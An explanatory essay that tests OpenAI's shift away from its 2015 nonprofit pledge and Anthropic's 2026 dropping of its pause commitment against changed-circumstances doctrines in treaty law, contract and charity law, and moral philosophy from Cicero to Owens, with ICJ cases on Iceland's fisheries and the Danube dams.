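# When changed circumstances excuse an organization from its promise: the tests in law and ethics, applied to AI labs

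## The promises at issue and what the labs say has changed

A changed-circumstances doctrine is any rule that ends, suspends or alters an obligation because conditions have changed since someone took it on. Treaty law, contract law and charity law each contain such rules, and moral philosophers have long debated when changed circumstances excuse private promises. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because two leading companies made public pledges and later changed course, citing changed circumstances. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced itself in 2015 as a nonprofit with no need for financial return, and today runs its business through a company with ordinary shareholders. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, pledged in 2023 to pause work on models it could not make safe enough, and dropped that pledge in February 2026.

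### The default and its exceptions

The law starts from the rule that agreements must be kept. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, and it goes back at least to the thirteenth-century canon lawyer Hostiensis. Its modern form for states is Article 26 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that lacks a withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice.

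The argument for narrow exceptions is that a promise is meant to give assurance for the occasions when the promisor would rather do something else. On nearly all of those occasions something has changed, such as a price, a competitor or an opinion about what is wise. If any change were enough of an excuse, a promise would hold only while the promisor still wished to perform, and nobody could plan around it. But a rule with no exceptions can hold people to a performance that neither side ever had in mind. Under the rival maxim, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), a promise holds only while the conditions it rested on last. Treaty law accepts that idea only as a limited exception. Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, is worded as a prohibition, barring a state from relying on such a change unless the change meets the listed conditions.

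### Excuse, release, permitted revision and breach

The law distinguishes four things that arguments about a dropped commitment often confuse. An excuse is a ground on which non-performance is not a breach, regardless of what the promisee wants. A release is the promisee's decision to give up the right to performance, and it requires no change in circumstances. A permitted revision relies on the promise's own terms, such as an amendment procedure or an escape clause (a term stating when the promisor may depart from the promise). A breach is non-performance without an excuse, a release or a permitted revision.

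The Vienna Convention distinguishes between excuse, release, exit under a treaty's own terms, and breach. Under Article 62, a sufficient change of circumstances can excuse a state, allowing it to leave even if the other parties object. Under Article 54(b), all the parties may agree to end a treaty at any time, which amounts to a release. Article 54(a) allows a state to leave in the way the treaty itself provides. Article 60 covers serious breaches, which include repudiating a treaty on grounds the Convention does not recognize. A state that leaves citing changed circumstances, and is wrong about them, has therefore broken the treaty even if it was sincere.

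Which of the four applies determines what evidence matters. An excuse depends on facts about the world, a release on whether the right person consented, and a permitted revision on the promise's wording and whether the promisor followed the procedure. A company therefore can't show that conditions changed by proving that its board duly approved a new policy, or show that it was released by proving that conditions changed.

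### The two pledges

OpenAI's pledge dates from 11 December 2015. In *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its aim as a nonprofit was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Conn (2015) posted a copy the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and the sentence about financial return is identical there. The announcement sets no duration or exit condition, names no promisee and does not use the word "promise".

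The phrase carries more weight than a slogan because OpenAI repeated it to officials. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI stated the same goal to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, when it applied in 2016 for recognition as a tax-exempt charity. The advocacy group Public Citizen pointed to the same words in the nonprofit's California registration when it urged the state's attorney general to investigate. "Nonprofit pledge" here means the 2015 statement.

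Anthropic's pledge took effect on 19 September 2023, with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, with stricter safeguards for models that could do more harm. Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. Scaling meant making models more capable, through more computing power in training or better algorithms.

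Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and also every three months. If a model crossed a warning line before the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and analyze the risk. If the model was in fact close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

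The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, summarized the company's undertaking as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This pause commitment ended on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy (2026), which pairs the company's own plans with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it kept that sentence in version 3.4, published in July 2026.

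In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where its policy did not require it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The stated purpose was to tighten security and improve alignment, the fit between a model's behavior and human intentions and values. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume when it sees fit, and the pause commitment was meant to remove that discretion.

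### What kind of promise each pledge is

The law that governs a promise depends on its form. A treaty is an agreement under international law, and a contract is a bargain between identified parties. A charitable trust or restricted gift ties property to a stated purpose. A published policy with no counterparty is a declaration that nobody accepted or gave anything in return for.

| Form of promise | Doctrine | What the doctrine does |
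|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Fundamental change of circumstances | Lets a state end or suspend the treaty |
| Contract | Frustration (English law) | Ends the contract when events make performance radically different from what the parties promised |
| Contract | Impracticability (American law) | Excuses performance when an event makes it extremely burdensome and contradicts a basic assumption, a shared belief about conditions on which the parties made the promise |
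| Contract | Hardship (many civil-law systems) | Calls first for renegotiation or adaptation when a promise has become excessively onerous |
| Contract | Common mistake | Applies to a shared false belief about facts as they already stood, so that nothing need have changed |
| Charitable trust or restricted gift | Cy-près | Lets a court redirect assets to a similar purpose when the original one has failed |
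| Charitable trust or restricted gift | Equitable deviation | Lets a court change how a trust runs while keeping its purpose |
| Published policy with no counterparty | None of its own | The other doctrines can serve only as analogies |

The treaty rules do not bind AI companies, because companies do not make treaties. Contract law governs the labs' dealings with investors, customers and suppliers, but it is hard to apply to a public pledge. English and American courts generally treat a promise as a contract only if something was given in return, though they sometimes protect a person who relied on a promise.

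Charity law binds OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware nonprofit corporation dating from 2015 (Delaware News, 2025), but how far that law reaches is disputed. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, addressed to California's attorney general, relies on the rule that a nonprofit organized and operating in California for charitable purposes holds all its assets for those purposes, as if in trust, and that the attorney general must police their use. In a May 2025 letter to the attorney general, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had breached what it called a "purported charitable trust". Elon Musk, one of the original donors, also sued over the company's change of course, and a jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026).

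The nonprofit pledge thus has two parts. OpenAI addressed the 2015 announcement to the public, and no one clearly has the power to enforce it as a bare statement. The charitable purposes in the nonprofit's filings apply to its assets, and state officials can enforce them. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general spoke of an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable to its responsibilities".

The pause commitment was a published policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described the RSP as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting", and in 2026 it called the RSP a "voluntary framework". Some related duties are legally binding. Anthropic committed in 2023 to requiring similar safety measures in its contracts with distributors, but those clauses bind the distributors. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require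 developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic addresses that duty through separate documents.

The doctrines in the table have no legal force over the pause commitment, but they are still worth applying as standards for judging it. Judges and treaty drafters had to work out how large a change must be to excuse a promise, who caused it and who should have foreseen it, in disputes where the promisor had a strong incentive to exaggerate. The analogy is weakest where a doctrine assumes that two sides divided the risks between them, because Anthropic did not negotiate its policy with anyone.

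### OpenAI's account, December 2024

OpenAI set out its reasons on 27 December 2024 in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had at first thought that progress relied on "key ideas produced by top researchers" and that supercomputing clusters mattered less. It later learned that it would need "far more compute [computing power], and therefore far more capital" than donations could supply. It had received $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts. By 2019 it estimated that it would have to raise around $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

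The cost was closely tied to the finding that "scaling large language models was a promising path to AGI". Large language models are the systems behind chatbots, trained on vast amounts of text. The finding is a version of the scaling hypothesis, the claim that AI capability rises predictably with more compute, data and model size, and that compute is therefore the main constraint.

OpenAI's remaining reasons concern the capital market of 2024. It wrote that investors, at the scale of money now involved, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares instead of the capped returns OpenAI had offered since 2019. Rivals were also investing more, and OpenAI said the "hundreds of billions" of dollars coming from major companies showed what it would take to keep pursuing its mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation,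 has controlled a company with conventional equity since October 2025.

The 2024 post was the second time OpenAI had argued that circumstances had changed. When it created its capped-profit arm in 2019, it wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, talent and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. The first argument was for leaving the pure nonprofit form and the second was for leaving the capped-profit one, so a test that excuses the first move does not necessarily excuse the second. OpenAI also said of its rewritten mission statement that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", which amounts to saying that it was still keeping its promise, rather than that it had an excuse for breaking it.

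### Anthropic's account, February 2026

Anthropic explained why it dropped the pause commitment in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, published the same day. Anthropic (2026) wrote that parts of the original plan had worked. The safeguards for ASL-3, the level for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, had proved feasible at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The company had also hoped that seeing a model cross a danger threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. It had expected that by the time models approached the highest levels, it would be coordinating with governments on safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone.

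Anthropic listed three developments that ran against those hopes. One was a "zone of ambiguity" in the tests of what models can do. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials produced results. Another was "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which governments put competitiveness and growth first and safety efforts had made little progress at the US federal level.

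The last was "requirements at the higher RSP levels that are very hard to meet unilaterally". Anthropic thought some of these requirements might prove impossible to meet without collective action. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

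Anthropic also wrote that the RSP "was always planned to be a living document". Here it is arguing that the policy allowed revision, and whether that is right depends on the policy's own terms, not on whether anything outside the company changed. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it called the commitments "our current best guess" and said that changes would need its board's approval.

Version 3.0 adds a further reason, which Anthropic calls a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so this part of its case depends on a forecast.

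## When a promise lapses by itself: the moral arguments

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that circumstances turned out differently from what they had expected. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether such a change can end a promise without anyone's agreement. One long tradition holds that it can, because every promise carries unspoken conditions and lapses when they fail. Later writers mostly kept this idea but accepted fewer grounds for a promise to lapse and made those grounds harder to meet.

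To compare the accounts, suppose a hospital promises a rural town that it will keep a clinic open for ten years, and the town drops its plan to open its own. In the fourth year, the cost of running the clinic doubles. The hospital can still pay, but only by postponing repairs and new equipment at its main site.

### Unspoken conditions, from Cicero to Grotius

The tradition's best-known examples come from *De Officiis* (*On Duties*), which the Roman statesman Cicero wrote in 44 BC. He based justice on two principles, that no one should come to harm and that people should protect the common interest. He argued that when circumstances change what those principles require, duty changes too. A person therefore need not keep a promise if keeping it would harm the promisee, or would harm the promisor more than it helped the promisee. An advocate who has agreed to appear in court may stay away if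 his son falls dangerously ill, and Cicero thought a client who complained would misunderstand duty. Someone keeping a sword for its owner should not return it if the owner demands it while insane.

The clinic is a harder case than the sword, because the town still wants the clinic and benefits from it. Cicero's comparison of harm and benefit might free the hospital anyway, since a large institution can often find a more valuable use for its money. But Cicero did not always decide by that comparison. He praised Regulus, a Roman general captured by the Carthaginians, who sent him home to negotiate a prisoner exchange after he swore to return if it failed. Regulus advised the Senate against the exchange and went back to be tortured to death, a loss far greater than anything Carthage gained. Cicero defended him by appealing to the sanctity of an oath. His case also differs from the advocate's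 in a simpler way, because nothing had changed between his swearing the oath and his leaving Rome, including the danger he faced.

Seneca's *On Benefits*, written in the following century, stated the unspoken condition in its broadest form. "All conditions must be the same as they were when I made the promise," he wrote, and any change left him free to reconsider. Taken literally, this would excuse people from almost any promise, but Seneca's examples are much stricter. He would go out to supper in the cold because he had promised to, but not in snow, and he would attend a betrothal feast with indigestion but not with a fever. He would keep a minor promise even to someone who turned out not to deserve it, to punish himself for promising rashly. So in practice he weighed the size of the change against the importance of what he had promised.

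Seneca was also writing about favors, where the recipient has usually given nothing in return, while the town in the example gave up its own plan. Doubled costs may be closer to the snow that excuses Seneca from a dinner than to the cold that doesn't, but the dinner host loses much less than a town left without a clinic.

In *Lying*, a part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, Thomas Aquinas used Seneca's view to decide whether a person who breaks a promise has lied. He answered that someone who meant his promise did not lie, but acts faithlessly if he later fails to keep it because he has changed his mind. Aquinas excused a person if the promise was to do something clearly wrong, or if the circumstances of the people and actions involved had changed. In the second case the person is not unfaithful, because he took the original conditions for granted when he promised. On this view,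 proof that OpenAI's founders meant what they said in 2015 would clear them of lying, but it would not settle whether the company later broke its word.

In *The Interpretation of Treaties*, a chapter of his 1625 work on the law of war and peace, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius rejected the general condition that every promise depends on things staying as they are. He wrote that this view "can by no means be maintained" unless their staying so was plainly the sole motive for the agreement. For example, a grant made in view of a marriage is void if the marriage never takes place. But people often have several motives, as Grotius pointed out, and then the failure of one is not enough to release them. The hospital may have wanted to serve patients, win referrals and earn the town's goodwill. Low running costs made its promise easier to give but were never the reason for giving it. Article 62 of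 the Vienna Convention similarly requires that the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.

Grotius kept a separate exception for performance that had become "too hard and intolerable". For example, a ruler who has promised troops to an ally may keep them if he needs his whole strength against danger at home. Grotius also accepted Cicero's example of the sick son, but thought Cicero had worded his rule too loosely. Grotius held that a promisor should not judge whether performance would still benefit the promisee, except in a case like the madman's sword, and that a trivial or imagined harm does not release the promisor. By this standard, the hospital would need to show something much worse than postponed repairs.

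The correction also applies to Anthropic's collective action argument against pausing alone. Anthropic is judging that keeping the promise would no longer serve the people it was meant to protect. Anthropic may be right, but under Grotius's rule the promisor's own judgment does not settle whether the promise still binds.

### Hobbes's test of newness

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considered a covenant in which two parties each promise to do something later and must trust each other meanwhile. He argued that where no government can enforce the covenant, any reasonable suspicion makes it void, because whoever performs first may get nothing back. But the suspicion must come from "something arising after the Covenant made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises*, 2008), such as a new fact or a new sign that the other side does not mean to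 perform. He reasoned that whatever failed to stop a person from promising should not later count as an obstacle to performing.

Hobbes was discussing fear that the other party would default, but his reasoning applies to other excuses. A promisor who knew of a risk and promised anyway accepted that risk. If nurses' pay was already rising when the hospital made its promise, a further rise on the same trend is not new in Hobbes's sense, but a sudden shortage of nurses after an epidemic would be. An event must be new to excuse the promisor, but newness is not enough, because many new events are trivial.

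Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pause commitment, so their mere existence fails the test. The political climate it cited could pass if that climate really did turn against regulation after 2023. In Hobbes's own case, though, the fearful party had received a promise in return and had come to doubt it. Anthropic adopted its policy unilaterally, so no competitor had promised it a pause that it could come to doubt.

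### What both sides understood

More than two centuries after Hobbes, Henry Sidgwick asked in *Methods of Ethics* whether the duty to keep promises is self-evident. Although the duty seemed to him simpler, more certain and more definite than the other ordinary moral rules he had examined, he found on reflection that it needed a series of qualifications, some precise and others vague.

Sidgwick counted changed circumstances among the difficult cases. He imagined a promise that someone makes freely and fairly, but whose effects turn out quite different from those foreseen. He wrote that probably everyone would agree that the promisee ought to release the promisor. If the promisee refuses, some people think the promisor remains bound in all cases, and others think a considerable change removes the obligation. Sidgwick found it hard to say how far the promisor was bound. Such disagreement among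 thoughtful people is a reason not to treat the duty to keep promises as self-evident in the cases where a promisor most needs guidance.

Sidgwick's positive rule, which is more useful here, is that a promise binds in so far as both sides understood it in the same way. He warned that the two sides often don't share unspoken understandings. An unspoken condition therefore doesn't count if only the promisor had it in mind. The hospital would have to show that the town, too, took "ten years" to mean "ten years if costs stay near their present level". The town dropped its own plan for a clinic, so it probably took the promise to mean ten years whatever the costs.

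### "I would not have promised had I known"

People who want to be free of a promise often rely on an argument that sounds like the tradition of unspoken conditions but claims much more. Set out in full, it runs:

1. When I promised, I believed that certain conditions would hold.
2. Those conditions do not hold.
3. Had I known that they would not hold, I would not have promised.
4. A promise does not bind anyone who would not have made it had they known how things would turn out.
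5. Therefore I am not bound.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an objector has to reject one of them. Premise 1 is false more often than it seems. Many people promise without thinking about future conditions, and others promise despite their doubts. If the hospital's board never discussed costs, it had no belief about them for events to prove wrong. If it had seen a forecast of rising pay, it had reason to expect roughly what happened. Minutes and budgets from the time are better evidence of what a promisor expected than later recollections. OpenAI described its early expectations about computing nine years after the pledge, so they would be best checked against documents from 2015.

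Premise 2 is a question of fact. The hospital can prove from its accounts that costs doubled, but Anthropic would have more trouble measuring a change in political climate.

Outsiders can rarely check Premise 3, because it concerns what the promisor would have done in a situation that never arose. It also tends to be true only of the exact promise made. A better-informed hospital might have promised five years, or a clinic open three days a week. OpenAI first responded to higher costs by offering capped returns, not ordinary shares, so if it had known the costs in 2015, it might have made a weaker promise instead of none. The argument would then excuse OpenAI only from the part of its promise that went beyond the weaker one.

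The main dispute is over premise 4. In its favor, a promisor's consent seems to create the obligation, and nobody can consent to what they do not foresee. Seneca wrote that a man "must be mad who keeps a promise made under a mistake". But the premise would cancel promises that plainly bind. An insurer would not have covered a house had it known that the house would burn down. A farmer would not have sold a crop in advance at a fixed price had he known that the market price would double. In both cases the other side wanted the promise as protection against that event, and the promisor consented to be bound without knowing the future. The town can also make a version of the argument against the hospital, since it would not have dropped its plan had it known that the hospital would leave.

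The premise is also mistaken because something can cause a promise without being a condition of it. In discussing fraud, Sidgwick distinguished a promise that both sides understand to depend on the truth of a statement from one made because of the statement, but unconditionally. If the statement is false, the conditional promise plainly does not bind, but it takes further argument to show that the unconditional one doesn't either. If even a deceived promisor needs that further argument, a promisor who merely guessed wrong about the future has a weaker case for being released.

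A more defensible version of premise 4 is that a promise stops binding when both sides understood it to depend on a condition and that condition fails. The argument then doesn't need premise 3 as a separate premise, because what the promisor would have done had it known is at most evidence of what the two sides understood.

### What modern theories imply

Modern philosophers have mostly asked why promises bind. Their answers imply different things about changed conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the central statements of each answer.

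John Rawls treated promising as a social practice with rules, like a game. His main rule, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is that a person who says "I promise to do X" must do X "unless certain excusing conditions obtain". Keeping promises is a matter of fairness on this view, because people who take the benefits of a just practice must also do their part. The excuses belong to the shared rules, so a promisor cannot add one when keeping the promise becomes inconvenient. Rawls gave no detailed list of excuses, but he held that the justice of the practice depends partly on how its rules define them. If doubled costs were a general excuse, towns would have little reason to rely on hospitals' promises, and hospitals would have less to offer towns. An excuse for costs that threatened a hospital with insolvency would damage the practice less.

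T. M. Scanlon objected that a broken promise chiefly wrongs the person who received it, not, as accounts like this imply, everyone who benefits from the practice of promising. *Promising* (Scanlon 1998) describes the rival view, that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations the promisor disappoints. His own version, Principle F, applies when the promisor deliberately leads the promisee to expect something, knows that the promisee wants assurance of it, acts to give that assurance, and has good reason to think he has succeeded. Both must also know all this. The promisor must then perform unless the promisee agrees otherwise or there is some "special justification".

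Principle F focuses on what the promisor gave assurance about. A town that asks for a ten-year promise wants to know that the clinic will survive bad years as well as good ones, so a rise in costs is unlikely to count as a special justification for closing it. The closure can wrong the town even if the town has lost nothing. Judith Jarvis Thomson's account is more demanding. She treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, and holds that breaking it wrongs the promisee only if the promisee suffers some loss. The abandoned plan for a second clinic would count as such a loss.

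Theories based on expectations have trouble with promisors nobody believes. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that his latest one creates no expectation. It would be strange if he owed less because of his bad record. An organization that drops a pledge should likewise get little credit for arguing that experienced observers never took the pledge at face value.

Joseph Raz's account explains why many changes should not enter the decision. A promise gives the promisor a reason to perform and also a reason to disregard most of the considerations against performing, which Raz called an exclusionary reason. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens gives the example of people who have made a promise and could enjoy some other entertainment instead. They leave its attractions out of their deliberations rather than weighing them against the promise. Cicero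 would have let the hospital compare the clinic with new equipment, but on Raz's account, a hospital that reopens this comparison every year is not treating its promise as a promise. A grave enough emergency could still count, because the promise excludes most opposing reasons but not all.

David Owens gives the promisee an even stronger position. He argues that people often want authority over other people's actions for its own sake, not just to predict or coordinate behavior. If a driver promises someone a lift home, the passenger gains the right to require it, and a change in the driver's circumstances does not by itself end that right. The hospital would likewise have to ask the town to waive its right, and the town could refuse. Without a waiver, the promise would end only because of changes that the town's authority never covered, and changes in ordinary running costs are unlikely to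 be among them.

Seana Shiffrin connects the power to promise with the ability to form close relationships "under conditions of equal respect". On her view, making a binding promise is one way a person exercises autonomy with others, and holding that person to it respects the choice. She is mainly concerned with personal relationships, but the argument has some force wherever one side is more powerful. If the hospital could revise its promise alone, the town would still depend on the hospital's goodwill, which the promise was supposed to change.

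These theories fit organizations less well than individuals. Raz noted that the value of powers such as promising needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them, and a hospital has no private life of the kind Shiffrin describes. This is a reason for caution about the hospital's interest in being able to promise, but not about the townspeople's interest in being able to hold it to its word, which is an ordinary human interest.

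A pledge to the public raises a further problem, because most theories require a promisee who takes up the promise in some way. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which fails if the recipient refuses it. Kyle Fruh argues that an oath can bind with no counterparty, so on his view the pause commitment could count as binding even though nobody accepted it. But without a counterparty, there is no shared understanding of the promise, so any conditions have to come from the published words and the setting in which Anthropic published them.

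### Lapsed promises and outweighed promises

A promise lapses when the obligation ends, and is outweighed when the obligation continues but a more important consideration prevails. The promisor may be right not to perform in either case, but what it owes afterward differs. The twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross introduced the term "prima facie duty" for a duty that holds other things being equal. A stronger duty can defeat it without making it disappear.

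Cicero's advocate has a good reason to miss the hearing, because his son is ill, but his client still needs a lawyer. The advocate ought to send word at once and help to find a replacement. If he does neither, the client has a fair complaint, though Cicero thought otherwise. In the sword case, the owner's insanity only suspends the duty to return the sword, because he can have it back once he has recovered.

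The hospital's promise would lapse by itself only in a case like the town's only mine closing and everyone moving away. The clinic would have nobody left to treat, and the hospital would owe little beyond a notice that it was closing. If the doubled costs instead force the hospital to choose between the clinic and the county's only emergency room, closing the clinic may be right, but the townspeople still lose something they had a claim to. The hospital should show them the figures, give them enough notice to make other arrangements, help transfer patients, and compensate the town for the plan it gave up. If it can afford to open the clinic two days a week, it should, because being unable to keep all of a promise does not cancel the part it can keep.

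Weighing may be the wrong way to describe the hospital's decision. If a promise works by excluding other considerations, as Raz and Owens maintain, the hospital cannot simply add up the benefits on each side. Its duty to emergency patients may also be an obligation that excludes other considerations. Owens observes that if obligations can conflict, the considerations that one obligation excludes may well include other obligations. The theory must then explain which obligation gives way. The townspeople's claim to an explanation and amends does not depend on that answer.

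A promisor has an interest in describing an outweighed promise as a lapsed one, because it owes nothing further after a lapse. Anthropic's collective action argument, that a lone pause could do more harm than good, is a case for outweighing, since it leaves the original reasons for pausing in place. If the argument is sound, Anthropic still owed the public an explanation, which it gave. It would also owe as much of the original protection as it can still provide, and a return to the commitment if the obstacle disappears. To owe nothing further, Anthropic would have to show that the pledge had depended on other developers and governments joining in, and that its readers in 2023 had understood it that way.

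## The treaty test: fundamental change of circumstances

Grotius allowed a promise to lapse if the circumstances that no longer held were plainly the only reason for making it, or if keeping it had become intolerable. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention turns similar ideas into a list of conditions, all of which a state must meet. The article binds only states, but international courts have considered it in cases with facts similar to those in the AI labs' explanations.

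### The elements of Article 62

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the article, listed five conditions in its 1966 commentary. To see how they work, suppose a state promises to supply its neighbor with gas from a particular field for thirty years, and an earthquake then cuts the field's output to a tenth.

The change must affect circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty. The field's output qualifies because the gas was already flowing, but the supplier's hope of finding a second field does not, because failing to find one would not change those original circumstances. The article also covers only a change "which has occurred", so a forecast that the field will run dry is not enough.

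The change must be fundamental, a word the article leaves undefined, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The international lawyer Robert Kolb points out in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the standard is "foreseen", not "foreseeable", so a state fails this condition only if the parties actually had the change in mind. Kolb reasons that if they did and wrote no rule for it, they cannot have thought it important enough to end the treaty.

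The old circumstances must also have been "an essential basis of the consent of the parties". Because this refers to "parties" in the plural, one side's private reason for signing is not enough. Warm relations between the two governments may explain why the supplier offered the deal, but both states relied on there being gas in the field when they agreed to the treaty.

Finally, the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. This condition compares what the state undertook to do with what it would have to do now. The supplier undertook to pump gas from its own field, but after the earthquake it would have to buy most of the gas abroad and ship it in. A rise in the market price of gas would make the supplier regret the treaty but would not change its duty.

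Even a state that meets all five conditions faces two exclusions. It cannot use a change of circumstances to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, because the Commission feared that such claims would cause dangerous friction. It also cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation it owes to another party to the treaty. A state that qualifies may suspend the treaty instead of ending it.

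### Why the drafters wrote a prohibition

The Commission thought that without such a rule, a state might act outside the law if a long-lived treaty came to burden it unduly and the other side refused any change. But it also expected states to abuse a generous rule, so it accepted the doctrine under strict conditions. It put the article in negative form ("may not be invoked ... unless") to emphasize that the ground was exceptional. The treaty therefore continues unless the state that wants to leave establishes every condition.

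The Commission also dropped the name *rebus sic stantibus* because it suggested that every treaty contains an unspoken term, as Seneca and Aquinas had thought promises did. The Commission preferred to present the doctrine as a rule of law based on fairness, regardless of what the parties had assumed.

The Commission's members disagreed about whether a government's new attitude or policy could ever count as a change of circumstances. Some wanted the article to rule this out. Others thought that went too far and gave the example of an alliance after one ally had radically changed its political alignment. The Commission left the exclusion out because it thought the conditions were already strict enough to defeat claims based merely on a change of policy. An organization's claim would fail for the same reason if only its strategy had changed, however good the new strategy is.

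### Iceland's fishing limits

The first major case on the article arose before the Convention took effect. In 1961 Britain and Iceland settled a fishing dispute through an exchange of notes. Britain stopped objecting to Iceland's exclusive fishing zone of 12 nautical miles. Iceland said it would keep working to extend the zone, but agreed to give six months' notice of any extension and to let either side take a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. When Iceland announced a 50-mile zone starting in September 1972, Britain took the dispute to the Court.

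Iceland refused to appear, but wrote to the Court that the 1961 agreement was no longer in force, partly because increasingly heavy fishing had changed the circumstances around its coasts. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973), the Court accepted that Article 62 largely reflected customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states even without a treaty. It held that a change must make an obligation so much more burdensome that performance becomes "something essentially different from that originally undertaken".

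The Court applied this test only to Iceland's duty to let it hear the dispute. Modern trawlers might threaten Iceland's fish stocks, but they did not change the duty Iceland had accepted in 1961 to appear before the Court. The dispute was also exactly the kind that the parties had agreed to send there. The Court added that Iceland had already benefited from Britain's acceptance of the 12-mile zone, and that it would be particularly wrong to let a state keep such a benefit while dropping what it had promised in return.

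Circumstances that did not excuse Iceland from its promise, including the state of the fish stocks, still affected what a fair settlement would look like. In 1974 the Court ruled that Iceland could not shut British boats out of the wider zone on its own authority, but that it had preferential rights there as a country dependent on fishing, and that the two states had to negotiate.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

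The fullest treatment of Article 62 is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a system of locks on the Danube as a joint investment, to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia responded with Variant C, a substitute scheme on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end in six days. That October Czechoslovakia put Variant C into operation, diverting 80 to 90 percent of the river's water. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up.

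The treaty set up a long-term joint operation and had no withdrawal clause. Neither side had intended to be free to leave at will. Hungary therefore had to justify leaving under the general law of treaties. It offered several grounds, including that a number of separate developments together amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances.

One was political. Hungary called the treaty a vehicle for "socialist integration", which had since disappeared, and both countries had moved to market economies. The Court agreed that politics had been relevant when the two governments made the treaty. But the treaty's purposes were energy, flood control and navigation, and the Court found that the political conditions of 1977 were not linked closely enough to those purposes to be an essential basis of consent. It said the same about the old economic system.

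Hungary also argued that the project had become less economically viable. The Court answered that the expected profit may have looked smaller in 1992 than in 1977, but that the record did not show a fall large enough to radically transform the parties' obligations.

The argument from new environmental knowledge and law failed for a different reason. The Court did not consider these developments "completely unforeseen", a phrase that seems to set a stricter test for the promisor than Kolb's reading does. The treaty required the parties to keep protecting water quality, nature and fishing through measures they would agree on. They could therefore take new knowledge into account within the project, so it was no reason to abandon the project.

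The Court then found that the changes, even taken together, did not transform what remained to be done. A promisor with several insufficient reasons therefore cannot assume that they will be sufficient in combination.

Two of Hungary's other arguments show how the law treats reasons that fall short of ending a treaty. Hungary claimed that performance had become impossible, a separate ground under Article 61. The Court noted that states at the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention had discussed extending this ground to a state that could not make payments because of serious financial difficulties. They recognized that such difficulties might excuse non-payment, but refused to let them end or suspend a treaty. Hungary also claimed a state of necessity, an emergency defense for a state protecting an essential interest against grave danger. The Court said that even a genuine necessity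 only makes a treaty dormant, and that the duty to comply revives when the necessity ends. This is much the same as the philosophers' distinction between an outweighed promise and a lapsed one.

The Court held that both states had broken the treaty but that the treaty was still in force. It was unwilling to let one state set aside an agreement that both had carried out "in considerable measure and at great cost".

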